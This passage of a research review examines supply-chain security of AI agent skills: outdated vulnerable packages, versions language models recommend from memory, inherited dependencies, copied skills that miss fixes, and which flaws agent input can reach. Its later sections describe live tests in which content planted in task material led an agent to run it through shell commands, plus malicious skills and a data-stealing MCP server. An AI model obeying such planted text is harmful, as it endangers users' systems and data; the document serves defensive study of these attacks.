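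Developers on established registries often have update bots that propose a change when a fixed version of a dependency comes out, and automatic checks that run whenever the code changes. Skill authors publish without these tools, according to Li and colleagues. They recommend that registries check pinned versions against OSV at publication, by which time most of the flaws are already public, and require a lock file for npm packages.

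### Repositories for language models

Outdated packages are also common in language model repositories. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source models. Of the 33 with a Python dependency file, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. The other 19 models had no such file, like most ClawHub skills.

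The 75.8% is not directly comparable with ClawHub's 49.6%. Liu, Hu and colleagues treated a range of versions as vulnerable if any version in it had a known flaw, although an installer would normally choose the newest. By this measure, 28.5% of the version ranges were vulnerable, compared with 19.8% of the exact pins. The repositories were also older, created in 2021 on average, so researchers had more time to find flaws in the versions those repositories listed.

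Only 9 of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. When maintainers did update a package because of a vulnerability, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed release.

Half of the flaws in the packages these projects used had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. An unchanged skill can therefore pass a scan on publication day and fail one a year later.

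### Versions that language models recommend

Programmers increasingly let a language model choose their packages. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. They asked for each answer in two formats, one with a version number in a comment beside each imported package and one with a separate requirements.txt file.

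The models gave a version for 27% to 95% of package uses in comments, depending on the model, but for only 6% to 59% in requirements files. Where a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026. They then checked every version against OSV data.

The package versions that models gave in comments were old. Each model's median version had come out 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months. The model had an August 2025 cutoff and was released in March 2026, so its typical recommendation was nearly two years old at release. More recent training data did not solve the problem, as Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, and also the longest gap.

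Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions appear more often in the documentation and code that models learn from. This would also explain why different models recommend the same versions. For requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, 75% of the recommendations were for version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. If such a version has a flaw, many unrelated projects end up with it.

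In the comment format, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks involved at least one package version with a known CVE. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of these CVEs were public before the model's cutoff.

These exposure figures overstate the models' own contribution. The test included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and some of the newest releases that the researchers filled in were vulnerable too. The most common vulnerable entry was Django 6.0.1, which was too recent for most of the models to know.

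In requirements files, GPT-5.4 named a version for only 6.45% of package uses, and 28.1% of its tasks still involved a vulnerable version. In comments, it named a version for 95.18% of package uses, and the share of tasks involving a vulnerable version rose to 46.2%. The difference suggests that choosing versions from memory added roughly 18 percentage points.

Telling the models to avoid versions with known CVEs made almost no difference. Giving them a checked version of each package reduced the share of tasks that were exposed to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some tasks were still exposed because 8.67% of the packages had a known CVE in every release and because the models added packages that were not on the list.

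Replacing a vulnerable version later can be difficult. For 95% of the vulnerable versions that Wang and colleagues identified, every release in the same major series (all the 2.x versions, for example) had at least one CVE, and moving to a new major series often means changing the code that uses the package.

### Agents that write skills

Coding agents do better in real projects than models do in this test. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares dependency changes made by agents with those made by people. It covers 117,062 changes from pull requests, which are proposals to alter a project's code, in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories.

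| | Coding agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a flaw that was already public | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Of the vulnerable choices, share with a fixed version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of the vulnerable choices, share that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

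These rates are much lower than Wang and colleagues' partly because they are measured per dependency instead of per task and include packages that have never had a known flaw. Agents working in a repository also seem to record versions more often. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents specified a version in 75.0% of the pull requests that added a dependency.

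The agents still introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed about three times as many as they introduced. Singla and colleagues could not tell whether agents and people were doing the same kinds of work, so differences in their tasks may explain some of the gap.

Writing a new skill is riskier than changing an established project, because the agent has no existing package list to follow and often nobody reviews the result. The task is closer to the test by Wang and colleagues, in which the models chose package versions from memory. An agent that chooses versions this way could easily publish a born-vulnerable skill. It is unclear how many skills on ClawHub began like this, because Li and colleagues did not separate skills written by agents from those written by people.

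An agent that writes a skill should look up the current release of each package, check that version against OSV and record it in both a standard dependency file and SKILL.md. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a general instruction to choose secure versions would achieve little. Building the lookup into the tool that creates or publishes skills would be more reliable, because it would then run every time. The check also has to run again after publication as new flaws come to light, whether the author pins exact versions or accepts newer ones.

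The agent that later uses the skill can reintroduce outdated packages. If SKILL.md names a package without a version, the agent writes the installation command itself and may add an old version number from memory.

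## Packages and services inherited from other skills

One skill can use another, and the skill it uses may need packages and services of its own. Suppose Priya publishes a skill that prepares expense reports. She instructs the agent in her SKILL.md to total any PDF receipts with Dana's invoice skill. When the agent reaches that step, it opens Dana's SKILL.md, installs version 2.1 of the PDF package and runs Dana's script. Priya's folder contains no code and names no package, so a scanner finds nothing there, even though her users get the flawed package.

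Skills inherit outside services in the same way. If Dana's skill looked up exchange rates through an MCP server, Priya's users would depend on that server too.

SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and Jia and colleagues were able to download 1,434,046 of them from GitHub. Only 0.52% of the downloaded files were exact copies of another, far below the 50.5% that Destefanis and colleagues found across public GitHub a month later. SkillsMP probably left out most exact duplicates at the time.

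### How the study found dependencies

Skill authors mention dependencies in many places, so the researchers built a tool, SkillDepAnalyzer, that reads a skill's front matter, instructions and scripts. It collects every sign of a dependency, such as an installation command, the name of another skill or a call to an outside service.

The tool then decides which of these signs to trust. An installation command is strong evidence of a dependency. If the author only mentions a package in passing, the tool looks up the name in the package registry and counts it only if the name matches exactly and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. It identifies other skills by comparing names, repositories and file paths. It leaves out uncertain matches.

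Finally, the tool looks up each package's own dependencies. It also analyses any skills that the first skill uses, in the same way, and continues until it finds nothing new. It records outside services but does not look inside them.

To test the tool, two researchers independently listed the dependencies in 500 skill files. They recorded 1,583 and 1,590 dependencies, of which 1,581 matched, and settled the rest by discussion. Of the dependencies the tool reported, 92% were on the final list (a precision of 0.92), and it found 98% of those on the list (a recall of 0.98). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

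Existing tools did much worse than SkillDepAnalyzer. On packages, the best conventional scanner scored 0.58, compared with 0.93 for SkillDepAnalyzer. A language model asked to extract all the dependencies scored 0.52 overall.

The tool also scored 0.95 in a separate test on 100 skills whose dependencies formed chains three to five levels deep. These results are strong, but errors could matter more in the full collection. The researchers chose the 500 files to include plenty of dependencies, but most skills have none, so there is more room for false alarms. A mistake about a popular skill also carries over to every skill that uses it. If the tool mistook an example command in that skill for a real requirement, thousands of skills could appear to inherit a package that none of them needs.

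### Missing versions and shared names

Nearly every skill has the name and description an agent needs to choose it, but far fewer include the details that would help a person or scanner check it. Only 20.12% give a version, and 1.40% have a field that could list dependencies. Yet the tool found at least one dependency in 36.60% of skills: 22.25% directly use an outside service, 15.48% a package and 8.92% another skill.

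Names are also a poor way to identify a skill. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other skill, and that 99.31% of these namesakes have different contents. If Priya refers only to "invoice-reader", her users may have a different skill with that name, and the agent may follow its instructions instead. An advisory that gave only the skill's name would leave users unsure whether it applied to theirs.

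Agent Skills requires the name in SKILL.md to match the name of its folder. The two differ in 11.57% of skills, which makes it even harder to tell which skill an author meant.

### How inherited dependencies add up

Amplification measures how much a skill inherits. It is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. A skill with two direct dependencies that bring in six more has an amplification of 3.

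The study's most striking example is a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95. It declares three other skills as dependencies and no packages. Those skills use further skills, which need packages, which need other packages. In total, the skill depends on 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. Of the 1,938, 1,935 are indirect, an amplification of 645 indirect dependencies for each direct one.

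Most skills inherit far less. The median amplification is 0.5, or one transitive dependency for every two direct ones.

| Type of dependency | Median amplification | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.5 | 23 | 130.5 | 979 |
| Skills | 0 | 4.1 | 34 | 347 |
| Packages | 0 | 47 | 350 | 1,754 |
| Services | 0 | 5 | 63.5 | 194 |

The Windows 95 skill has no direct packages, so calculating its package amplification would mean dividing by zero. Judging by the maximum of 1,754, the researchers seem to have divided by one in such cases, which turns the ratio into a plain count of packages.

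The counts also include optional dependencies. The agent opens another skill only when a task calls for it, so someone designing a single web page would probably install only some of the 1,754 packages. The total is closer to an upper limit on what the skill could bring in.

Jia and colleagues found that many high-amplification skills coordinate a larger job. These skills delegate the work to a few other skills, which bring in the packages. A review of only the coordinating skill therefore misses most of the code that could run.

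Some packages spread mainly by inheritance. For example, 1,495 skills directly use rimraf, a JavaScript package that deletes folders, and another 5,160 inherit it from other skills. Across all skills, 71.87% of the links to npm packages and 73.33% of the links to PyPI packages come through another skill.

Skills also tend to depend on the same few skills and packages. The researchers measured this with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all are used equally and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all use. It was 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 in an earlier study of npm. A flaw in a widely used skill can therefore affect many others, but a single fix can also help many users if they receive it.

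Many skills refer back to each other in loops, which makes them hard to review or update separately. One collection about storing bitcoin contains 140 such skills. The study reports that 30.41% of skills with dependencies have a loop somewhere among them. Fewer than a quarter of skills with dependencies use another skill at all, so this figure must cover a narrower group.

### What skills inherited unseen

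The researchers also searched for packages, services and skills named in public security reports. They searched for axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, and the programming tool Nx because attackers had compromised releases of both. They also looked for wording and code that can indicate danger.

| What the researchers searched for | Skills that have it | Only through a dependency | Share inherited |
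|---|---|---|---|
| The axios package | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98.01% |
| The Nx package | 81 | 53 | 65.43% |
| MCP services reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 27 | 93.10% |
| Skills reported as malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.40% |
| Code patterns for downloading and running remote files | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.77% |
| Wording typical of prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 | 64.61% |

A reader who doesn't follow dependencies would find axios in only 68 of the 3,413 skills that have it, but would find 168 of the 194 cases involving reported malicious skills. Skills with axios make up only about 0.24% of the collection, and the 29 skills with a reported MCP service make up about 0.002%.

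The attack on axios affected particular releases and most were safe, so having the package does not necessarily mean having a harmful version. Jia and colleagues found that the installation instructions they inspected did not specify a version, so the risk depends on when the user installs the package. Someone who installed it while a harmful release was the newest could have received that release. After the registry removes the harmful release, new installations normally get a safe version.

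Most of the MCP services on the list likewise have ordinary flaws that affect only some versions. An exception is postmark-mcp, a server that its publisher used to steal emails. The researchers found a skill that still referred to it, and other skills in the same repository depended on that skill.

The clearest danger comes from known malicious skills. The researchers found copies of two, clawhub1 and clawbhub, in a GitHub repository of agent skills, even though security firms had already reported the originals. Other skills in that repository could lead an agent to the copies. The researchers told the repository's developers. The researchers checked only selected cases by hand, so some of the 194 cases in the table may be harmless skills that share a name with a malicious one.

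Matches for dangerous wording and code are weaker evidence. A legitimate skill may download and run an installer, and a skill about computer security may quote a prompt injection as an example. The study treats these matches as reasons to look more closely, not as confirmed flaws.

The study did not look up the version of every inherited package in a vulnerability database. Li and colleagues looked up package versions for ClawHub, but only for packages listed in a skill's own dependency files. Neither study established how many skills inherit a package version with a known flaw.

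### Proposed remedies and their adoption

Jia and colleagues propose that skill authors list separately the skills, packages and services their skill needs, with a source and version for each. They also suggest lock files for skills and an audit command that warns users about known vulnerabilities anywhere in a skill's dependencies. The command is modeled on npm's audit, which sends a project's list of dependencies to the registry and returns the known vulnerabilities.

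The tool also produces a SkillBOM, a machine-readable inventory of everything a skill depends on. Ordinary software already has such inventories, called bills of materials, in the standard formats SPDX and CycloneDX. SkillBOM adds skills and outside services, and it can be converted to the standard formats so that existing security tools can read it.

The researchers did not test whether these measures reduce risk. A list of dependencies is reliable only if skill authors fill it in accurately, and very few provide one today. A registry could use a tool like the researchers' to produce the list when an author publishes a skill, then ask the author to correct it. An audit command could also produce too many warnings to be useful. Attackers could exploit few of the known flaws that Li and colleagues found in ClawHub skills, and checking inherited packages would add many more warnings.

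Several registries and installers have adopted parts of the proposal:

- **ClawHub.** Authors can list the programs, access keys and packages that a skill needs, and ClawHub checks the list against the skill's code, according to OpenClaw's *Skill format*. There is no field for another skill. The installer keeps a lock file of installed skills, but OpenClaw's *CLI* describes no command that checks them for known vulnerabilities.
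- **OpenAI.** An author can declare that a skill needs an MCP server and give its address, as OpenAI's *Build skills* explains.
- **Claude Code.** A plugin, which can bundle skills and MCP servers, can require other plugins and set a range of acceptable versions. Claude Code installs them automatically, but Anthropic blocks dependencies from a different marketplace by default.
- **Skill installers.** Vercel's Skills CLI keeps lock files with each skill's source and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its folder. GitHub (2026) writes similar details into SKILL.md itself, so they stay with the skill when someone copies it. Both record where a skill came from, which is different from listing what it needs.

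A version range in Claude Code can delay a fix. If an author accepts only 2.1 releases and the fix appears in 2.2, users do not get it until the author changes the range.

The most complete system is the Agent Package Manager (APM), an open-source tool from Microsoft. A project lists the skills and MCP servers it needs in one file, and APM installs them along with their dependencies. According to Microsoft's *Lockfile specification*, APM records the exact version of each item and which other item brought it in. Microsoft's *APM* says the tool can also export this record as a bill of materials in either standard format. If a transitive dependency requires an MCP server, APM blocks the server until the user allows it, according to Microsoft's *Security Model*.

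APM still would not have warned Priya's users. Its lock file covers skills, other agent files and MCP servers, but not the PyPI package that Dana's script needs. Microsoft says *apm audit* checks for hidden characters and for files that have changed since installation, but mentions no search for known vulnerabilities. None of these tools combines a full list of skills, packages and services with an audit for known flaws.

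A shared way to declare dependencies would be easiest to introduce through the Agent Skills format, which dozens of products support. GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* explains that Anthropic, which created the format, still controls it. Others can propose changes in a discussion on GitHub. Until the format gains a dependency field, each company can add its own, and one agent may not recognize a dependency declared for another.

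*Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) found only 126 public GitHub repositories that used APM in June 2026. In 78 of these, people still maintained some agent files by hand, so APM's lock file did not list them all.

Developers also rarely changed their APM dependency lists after creating them. Of 192 lists, 161 had at most three saved changes, including the first. Of the other 31, 27 had gained new dependencies, but only 16 had a change to a dependency's version or source. This does not prove that the projects use outdated skills, because APM was new and developers can update the lock file without editing the list. But if nobody updates the lock file, the project will miss fixes, as it would with any pinned version.

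## Copied skills that do not receive fixes

Lock files and update commands help only when a tool installed the skill and recorded its source. Many skills instead spread when somebody copies the folder into a repository, and everyone who uses that repository gets the skill.

Omar copied Dana's invoice skill this way, and he now gets no notice of her fix. Git, the system that stores a project's history on GitHub, recorded when he added the files but not that they came from Dana, because copying files does not copy their history. The skill format does not require a field for the origin either.

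A GitHub fork copies a whole repository and keeps a link to the original, but its owner still has to bring in later changes. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) listed 67,264 forks of six popular skill repositories. About 90% had apparently received no changes after their first five minutes, either from their owners or from the original. Some of those owners may have forked a repository only to bookmark it.

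### What a copied file loses

Developers copied code between projects long before skills existed. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 690,500 cases of such copying. A copied file has no package name or version, so the tools that check packages for new releases, known flaws and licence conflicts cannot look it up.

Only 4.3% of the copies had a usable record of their origin, and 2.0% had one that also identified the version. Some of the 690,500 cases are coincidences, such as two projects that generated the same file, but even developers who deliberately copied an entire outside library into their project recorded its source only 10.5% of the time.

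Such copies can stay vulnerable for years. The Point Cloud Library, a project for processing 3D scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib. The zlib developers fixed a flaw in that code, CVE-2016-9840, but the copy did not receive the fix for nearly nine years.

### Reconstructing who copied from whom

The collection by Destefanis and colleagues shows which repositories hold the same SKILL.md, but not which had it first. Seddik worked out the order from the files' git history, dating each repository's adoption of a skill by the first commit (a saved change in git) that contained the skill. The resulting network has 2,193,119 adoptions and leaves out forks.

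To find the source of a copy, Seddik looked at commits that added ten or more skills at once, and assigned no source to smaller commits. Suppose Omar adds 20 skills in one commit, and 16 of them already exist elsewhere. If a large catalogue held 12 of those 16 before his commit, the catalogue counts as his source for those 12, even though Dana wrote one of them.

Seddik checked the method on 1,534 folders where an installer had recorded the skill's source and date. The estimated date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had held the skill earlier in 99.1%. But the method identified that source in only 26.7% of cases. When it missed, it usually pointed to a catalogue instead.

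Seddik therefore treats the network as a map of how skills are distributed, not of who wrote them. Its individual links are unreliable even for that purpose, because the installer's record should name the repository that supplied the skill. The dates and broad patterns are more reliable. For example, most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other, and bulk copying from catalogues accounts for far more of the spread than people choosing single skills. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories through chains of copies up to 12 steps long. A fix passed along by hand would have to be copied at every step to reach the end of a chain.

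### How often copies keep up

Seddik tracked groups of repositories that held identical copies of a skill. When a group changed, every copy moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases. The odds of this were 3.32 times higher when one owner held all the copies.

Under this strict test, a fix that 49 of 50 copies adopt still counts as an inconsistent change. An inconsistent change may also be a local edit, such as a company's own file paths, that no other copy needs.

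By a more direct measure, 20.9% of copies followed later edits to their source. This figure depends on the weak source assignment, since a copy that kept up with its real source could count as a failure if the method had recorded a catalogue instead.

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, used names and text to match skills published on skills.sh with 2,462 copies in other GitHub repositories. About three quarters of the copies were nearly identical to the published skill when they were added, and 53% never changed afterwards. For 40.2% of the unchanged copies, the published skill had since changed.

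Gao and colleagues also found 689 copies that their owners had edited and whose source had changed. Of these, 62.3% did not match the new published version. Their numbers imply that the source changed for about 1,210 copies, and that about 260 of those (21%) matched the new version. This is very close to Seddik's figure, although the two methods have different weaknesses. Gao and colleagues miss copies that someone renamed or heavily rewrote. They also count a copy as matching if it is at least 99% similar, so an outdated copy could pass after a tiny edit.

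| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes to a group of identical skills that reached every copy (Seddik) | 11.1% |
| Skill copies that followed a later edit of their source (Seddik) | 20.9% |
| Skill copies that matched their source after it changed (calculated from Gao and colleagues) | About 21% |
| Copied code files with a known vulnerability that later received a fix (He and colleagues) | 47% to 84% |

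The last row is a range because He and colleagues could not observe every repair. The exact fixed file later appeared in the project in 47% of cases, and somebody later changed the vulnerable file in 84%, though not necessarily to fix it.

The comparison makes skills look worse than it should. He and colleagues looked only at security fixes, which people have a strong reason to adopt, while the skill studies counted edits of any kind. The code files also had much more time to receive updates. The median delay, where He and colleagues could measure it, was 640 days, about twice the ten months that Seddik's data covers.

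Few edits to skills are security fixes. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the changes to 5,628 frequently edited skills. Half of the changes improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding a missing step. A security purpose seemed to be behind 1,156 commits, and the researchers confirmed 876 of these by hand.

Even those 876 commits rarely reduced the number of serious security warnings. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on each skill before and after the change. The number of serious warnings fell in 15.2% of cases with Cisco's scanner and in 10.8% with Snyk's, but it usually stayed the same and sometimes rose. The scanners may have missed real repairs, but most outdated copies are probably missing better instructions, not a security fix.

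None of these studies measured how often a security fix to a skill reaches its copies. Tracing the 876 commits through Seddik's network would be a start, but a better method would be to begin with confirmed vulnerabilities and check each known copy for the corrected code, as He and colleagues did.

### Finding copies by similarity

When a registry learns of a flaw, it could search for copies even if nobody recorded where they came from. Byte-identical copies are easy to find by their hash. Destefanis and colleagues group their collection this way, but they compare only SKILL.md. Two folders with the same instructions may contain different scripts, so finding every copy of Dana's faulty script would require hashing the script too.

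Finding edited copies requires a similarity search. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares the front matter, instructions and code of two skills to detect clones, meaning skills with closely matching content. On a test set of 300 pairs, it found 139 of the 150 clone pairs and wrongly flagged 7 other pairs. The researchers then ran it with a stricter threshold on 137,470 skills from SkillsMP. It found 1.06 million clone pairs, and 66.8% of the skills had at least one clone. In 95.3% of the clone pairs, the two skills had different authors.

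Zhu and colleagues warn that similarity does not prove that one skill came from another. Two authors may have written similar instructions independently or copied the same third skill. The tool may also flag unrelated skills as clones. It scored about 5 billion pairs, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false clones, nearly half the number reported. The real rate may be much lower, since most pairs are easy to tell apart, but a test with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to show that.

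The study also found that 67% of skills were "superseded" in groups of at least three similar skills with the same name. A skill was superseded if another in its group was at least as good on length, number of code blocks and amount of prose, and better on at least one. A longer skill isn't necessarily newer or safer, so the figure does not mean that 67% of skills lack a fix.

Another test shows how a similarity search might work after a security warning. The researchers started with 938 skills that contained risky code patterns, such as embedded passwords or commands that give an outsider remote control. The search found 6,376 related skills, but only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same pattern. A reviewer could use the results to decide where to look, but if every owner were warned automatically, most of the warnings would be wrong. A legitimate skill can also closely resemble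 a clone that an attacker has altered to steal data.

### Which repositories to review first

Nobody can review millions of skills by hand, so it helps to know which repositories others copy from. Seddik found almost no relationship between a repository's GitHub stars and the number of copies taken from it. In a test using data from before 1 April 2026, ranking repositories by past copies identified 4.0 times as many later copies as ranking them by stars. Most of the leading sources without stars were ordinary projects, which a reviewer looking for popular skill collections would probably overlook. SkillsMP uses stars to estimate popularity, according to Gao and colleagues, but people can buy fake ones.

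Seddik then modeled how repositories choose a source when they copy many skills at once. The model includes how many skills each possible source holds, how often others have copied from it, its stars and its age. For commits that add 10 to 99 skills, the coefficient for past copies is 1.64 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a source's past copies roughly triples its odds of being chosen next.

To test whether the model could guide reviewers, Seddik fitted it to data from before 1 April 2026 and ranked the repositories. He estimated that removing all high-risk skills from the top 100 would have prevented 14.9% of later high-risk adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most starred repositories. The model also did better when Seddik moved the cut-off date a month earlier or later, and in a separate simulation of how skills spread.

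Even an ideal choice of repositories, made in hindsight, would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions. Roughly half involved new skills, which earlier reviews could not have removed. Reviewers do have some time to act, since a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in the first week.

The 14.9% is probably optimistic. It is based on the assumption that people who could not get a skill from a reviewed repository would not find it elsewhere, although catalogues often hold the same skills. It also relies on a method that identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of checked cases. Reviewers cannot delete files from other people's repositories, so they would need the owner or GitHub to cooperate, or a registry to stop listing the skill.

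The "high-risk" label describes what a skill can do, not whether it does harm, so the result is best used to focus reviewers' time where it reaches the most users. The comparison with stars is the strongest part of the result because the gap is so large.

### Linking to a source instead of copying it

Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as versioned references. A project would store the address of the original skill and an exact version, and a tool would fetch the files. Users could then see when their version was out of date.

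GitHub's update command checks each installed skill for changes using the source recorded in it, according to GitHub's *gh-skill-update*. The command skips skills that the user has pinned. A folder that someone copied by hand has no recorded source to check.

Local edits make updates harder because a new version could overwrite the edits. Wu and colleagues examined 1,126 sets of changes fork owners made to published skills. Many owners added steps or rules, and 8.5% of the sets included corrections to the instructions. A scan flagged 18.6% of the sets for adding sensitive content, most often mentions of passwords or private files, but Seddik found that most such lines replaced similar content in the original.

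*@skills* proposes that users who don't plan to change a skill follow the provider's version, and that those who do save their own copy with a small file recording its origin, date and exact revision. The copy would not update itself, but an agent could compare it with both the original revision and the latest one to separate the user's edits from the provider's. Such records are easy to lose. Gao and colleagues found that people who customised a skill often removed its licence or author information.

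If a reference always follows the newest version, it brings users fixes but also any harmful change made by the publisher or by someone who has taken over the publisher's account. A copy made before the change does not include it. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if the user gives no version, the tool uses the latest tagged release, or the current state of the main branch if there is no release.

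Updating can also give a skill new capabilities. Seddik found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. This imbalance occurred mainly when copies adopted another version of the skill, while edits that owners made themselves added and removed capabilities about equally often.

A reference can also stop working. Gao and colleagues could not retrieve about 7% of the skills they selected from skills.sh because the repositories had been deleted or made private. Existing copies of those skills would still work, but they would have no source for fixes.

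Finally, many skills have no version numbers. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compared several marketplaces and found that only ClawHub provided version information. Most of the software-engineering skills on ClawHub had not been updated since their first release. On GitHub, a commit hash can identify an exact version instead. A new hash shows that the source has changed, but users still need the publisher to say whether the change fixes a vulnerability.

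## Which known vulnerabilities an agent can trigger

Most scanners do not check whether an attacker's input can reach the flaws they report. Finding out takes a manual code review or a test with a running agent.

### Flagged, confirmed and reachable

A flaw is flagged if a scanner has reported it, confirmed if a person has also examined it and judged it real, and reachable if input handled by the agent can trigger it. In Dana's invoice skill, a scanner might flag the line that puts the file name into a shell command, and a reviewer would confirm that nothing checks the name first. The flaw is reachable because the agent gives the script the names of invoices sent by strangers.

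Li and colleagues scanned the Python and JavaScript code in ClawHub skills for places where input from the agent could run as a command or as code. The scanner flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315 of them, a precision of 37.1%. Most of the other 533 alerts came from mistakes in the scanner's analysis. In 111 cases, the input came from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a setting chosen by whoever installed the skill.

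This boundary was sometimes hard to draw. A second researcher independently labelled all 848 cases, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers disagreed mainly about whether the agent or the user sets a particular value.

The count of 315 skills is also a minimum. When the researchers extended the scan to two more types of JavaScript file, they confirmed another 32. They only partly checked shell scripts.

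One confirmed skill sends excerpts from e-books to a language model, asks it for a program that finds the chapters, and runs whatever program the model returns. Instructions hidden in a book could make the model add harmful code to that program. In 81 of the flagged skills, SKILL.md tells the agent to pass text from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script.

### Why most package flaws are out of reach

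Agent input reaches the vulnerable function in only 47 (3.0%) of the 1,555 ClawHub skills that use a package version with a known flaw. Li and colleagues recorded the vulnerable function for each advisory, the input that triggers the flaw and any other conditions required, then checked the affected skills against these records.

Many skills never use the affected package. The 1,555 skills produce 21,012 combinations of a skill and a CVE:

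| How the skill uses the affected package | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lists it but never loads it | 9,239 | 44.0% |
| Needs it only during development | 5,220 | 24.8% |
| Has it only in test files | 1,414 | 6.7% |
| Loads it when the skill runs | 5,139 | 24.5% |

The long package lists that a few authors copied from their own computers probably account for much of the first row.

Loading an affected package is not enough to trigger its vulnerability either. The reviewers found 627 skills that load an affected package when they run, and the 47 make up 7.5% of these. A large package has many functions, and an advisory may concern just one. For example, a skill that only resizes photos with the image library Pillow is unaffected by a flaw in the function that Pillow uses to evaluate formulas.

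Other flaws matter mainly to servers. Denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or overload a program, account for 417 of the 1,838 advisories. Two of the three most common reachable flaws let crafted input crash or hang a skill's script, so Li and colleagues go too far in arguing that denial-of-service flaws always need a server role, which an agent never takes.

The third is a flaw in the requests package that can leak stored passwords. It affects 15 of the 47 skills, but only if the user keeps passwords in a particular file. Only 5 of the 47 have a reachable flaw of a type that matters more for agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code or read files outside a permitted folder. Dana's PDF flaw would belong to this group, since her script opens every invoice it receives.

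### Testing the flaws in a sandbox

Li and colleagues also tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using harmless test input and fake passwords. They succeeded with 21 of the 22 flaws in the skills' own code, failing only on a database flaw where the skill rejected the input. They could not exploit any of the 14 package flaws. The other four cases were skills suspected of printing passwords or keys, and three did.

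The agent could not trigger the 14 package flaws. In eight cases, the skill did not load the package, did not call the vulnerable function, or did not let the agent's input reach it. In four more, the skill did not use the feature named in the advisory. One skill loaded a patched copy of the package, and only another library used the outdated copy. The last flaw was reachable, but exploiting it required an outsider to connect to a server.

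These results show a clear difference but do not give reliable rates, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different types of flaw. Even in a random sample, finding no exploitable flaw among only 14 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The review of all 1,555 skills is better evidence of how rarely agent input reaches package flaws.

### Testing with a live agent

The sandbox test delivered the input straight to the skill. In a real attack, the agent first has to choose the skill and pass the attacker's text to it. Li and colleagues tested this step on a random sample of 200 flagged skills that they had not used in the sandbox. They planted harmless test content in material that the agent read for its task, then checked whether the content ran.

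The planted text ran in 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of these, the agent had copied the text into a shell command, and the shell ran part of it as a separate command before the skill started, so the skill's own code was not the cause. Reviewers had dismissed the alerts for 56 of the 97 skills as false.

The researchers then ran the 97 skills again with two tools. With the general command shell, the content ran in 92 (94.8%). The second tool took the program's name and each argument separately, so no shell could interpret the arguments as commands. With this tool, the content ran in only 10 (10.3%), each time through the skill's own flaw.

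| What happened in the live test | Flaw confirmed by reviewers | Alert dismissed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Content ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Content ran, but not through the skill's own flaw | 31 | 56 |
| Content reached the flagged code, but a required package was missing | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked the content | 3 | 15 |
| The agent did not get the content to the flagged code | 13 | 54 |
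| Total | 70 | 130 |

The table supports the manual review, since the content never ran through the flagged code of any skill the review had dismissed. In live attacks, only 10 of the 70 confirmed flaws (14%) let the content run. If the attacks had also succeeded in all 13 cases with a missing package, the figure would be 33%.

Removing the agent's general shell stopped most of the attacks without a change to any skill. The test did not cover how well an agent does its ordinary work without that shell. To stop the remaining attacks, skill authors still have to make their scripts check input.

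The main weakness of the live test is that its agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, so the exact percentages may be quite different for current models. The researchers tried the larger GPT-4o on only five skills in a pilot, where it refused the most obvious attacks but not all of them. The skills also came from a single registry, and most of the flaws were in code that one scanner had selected.

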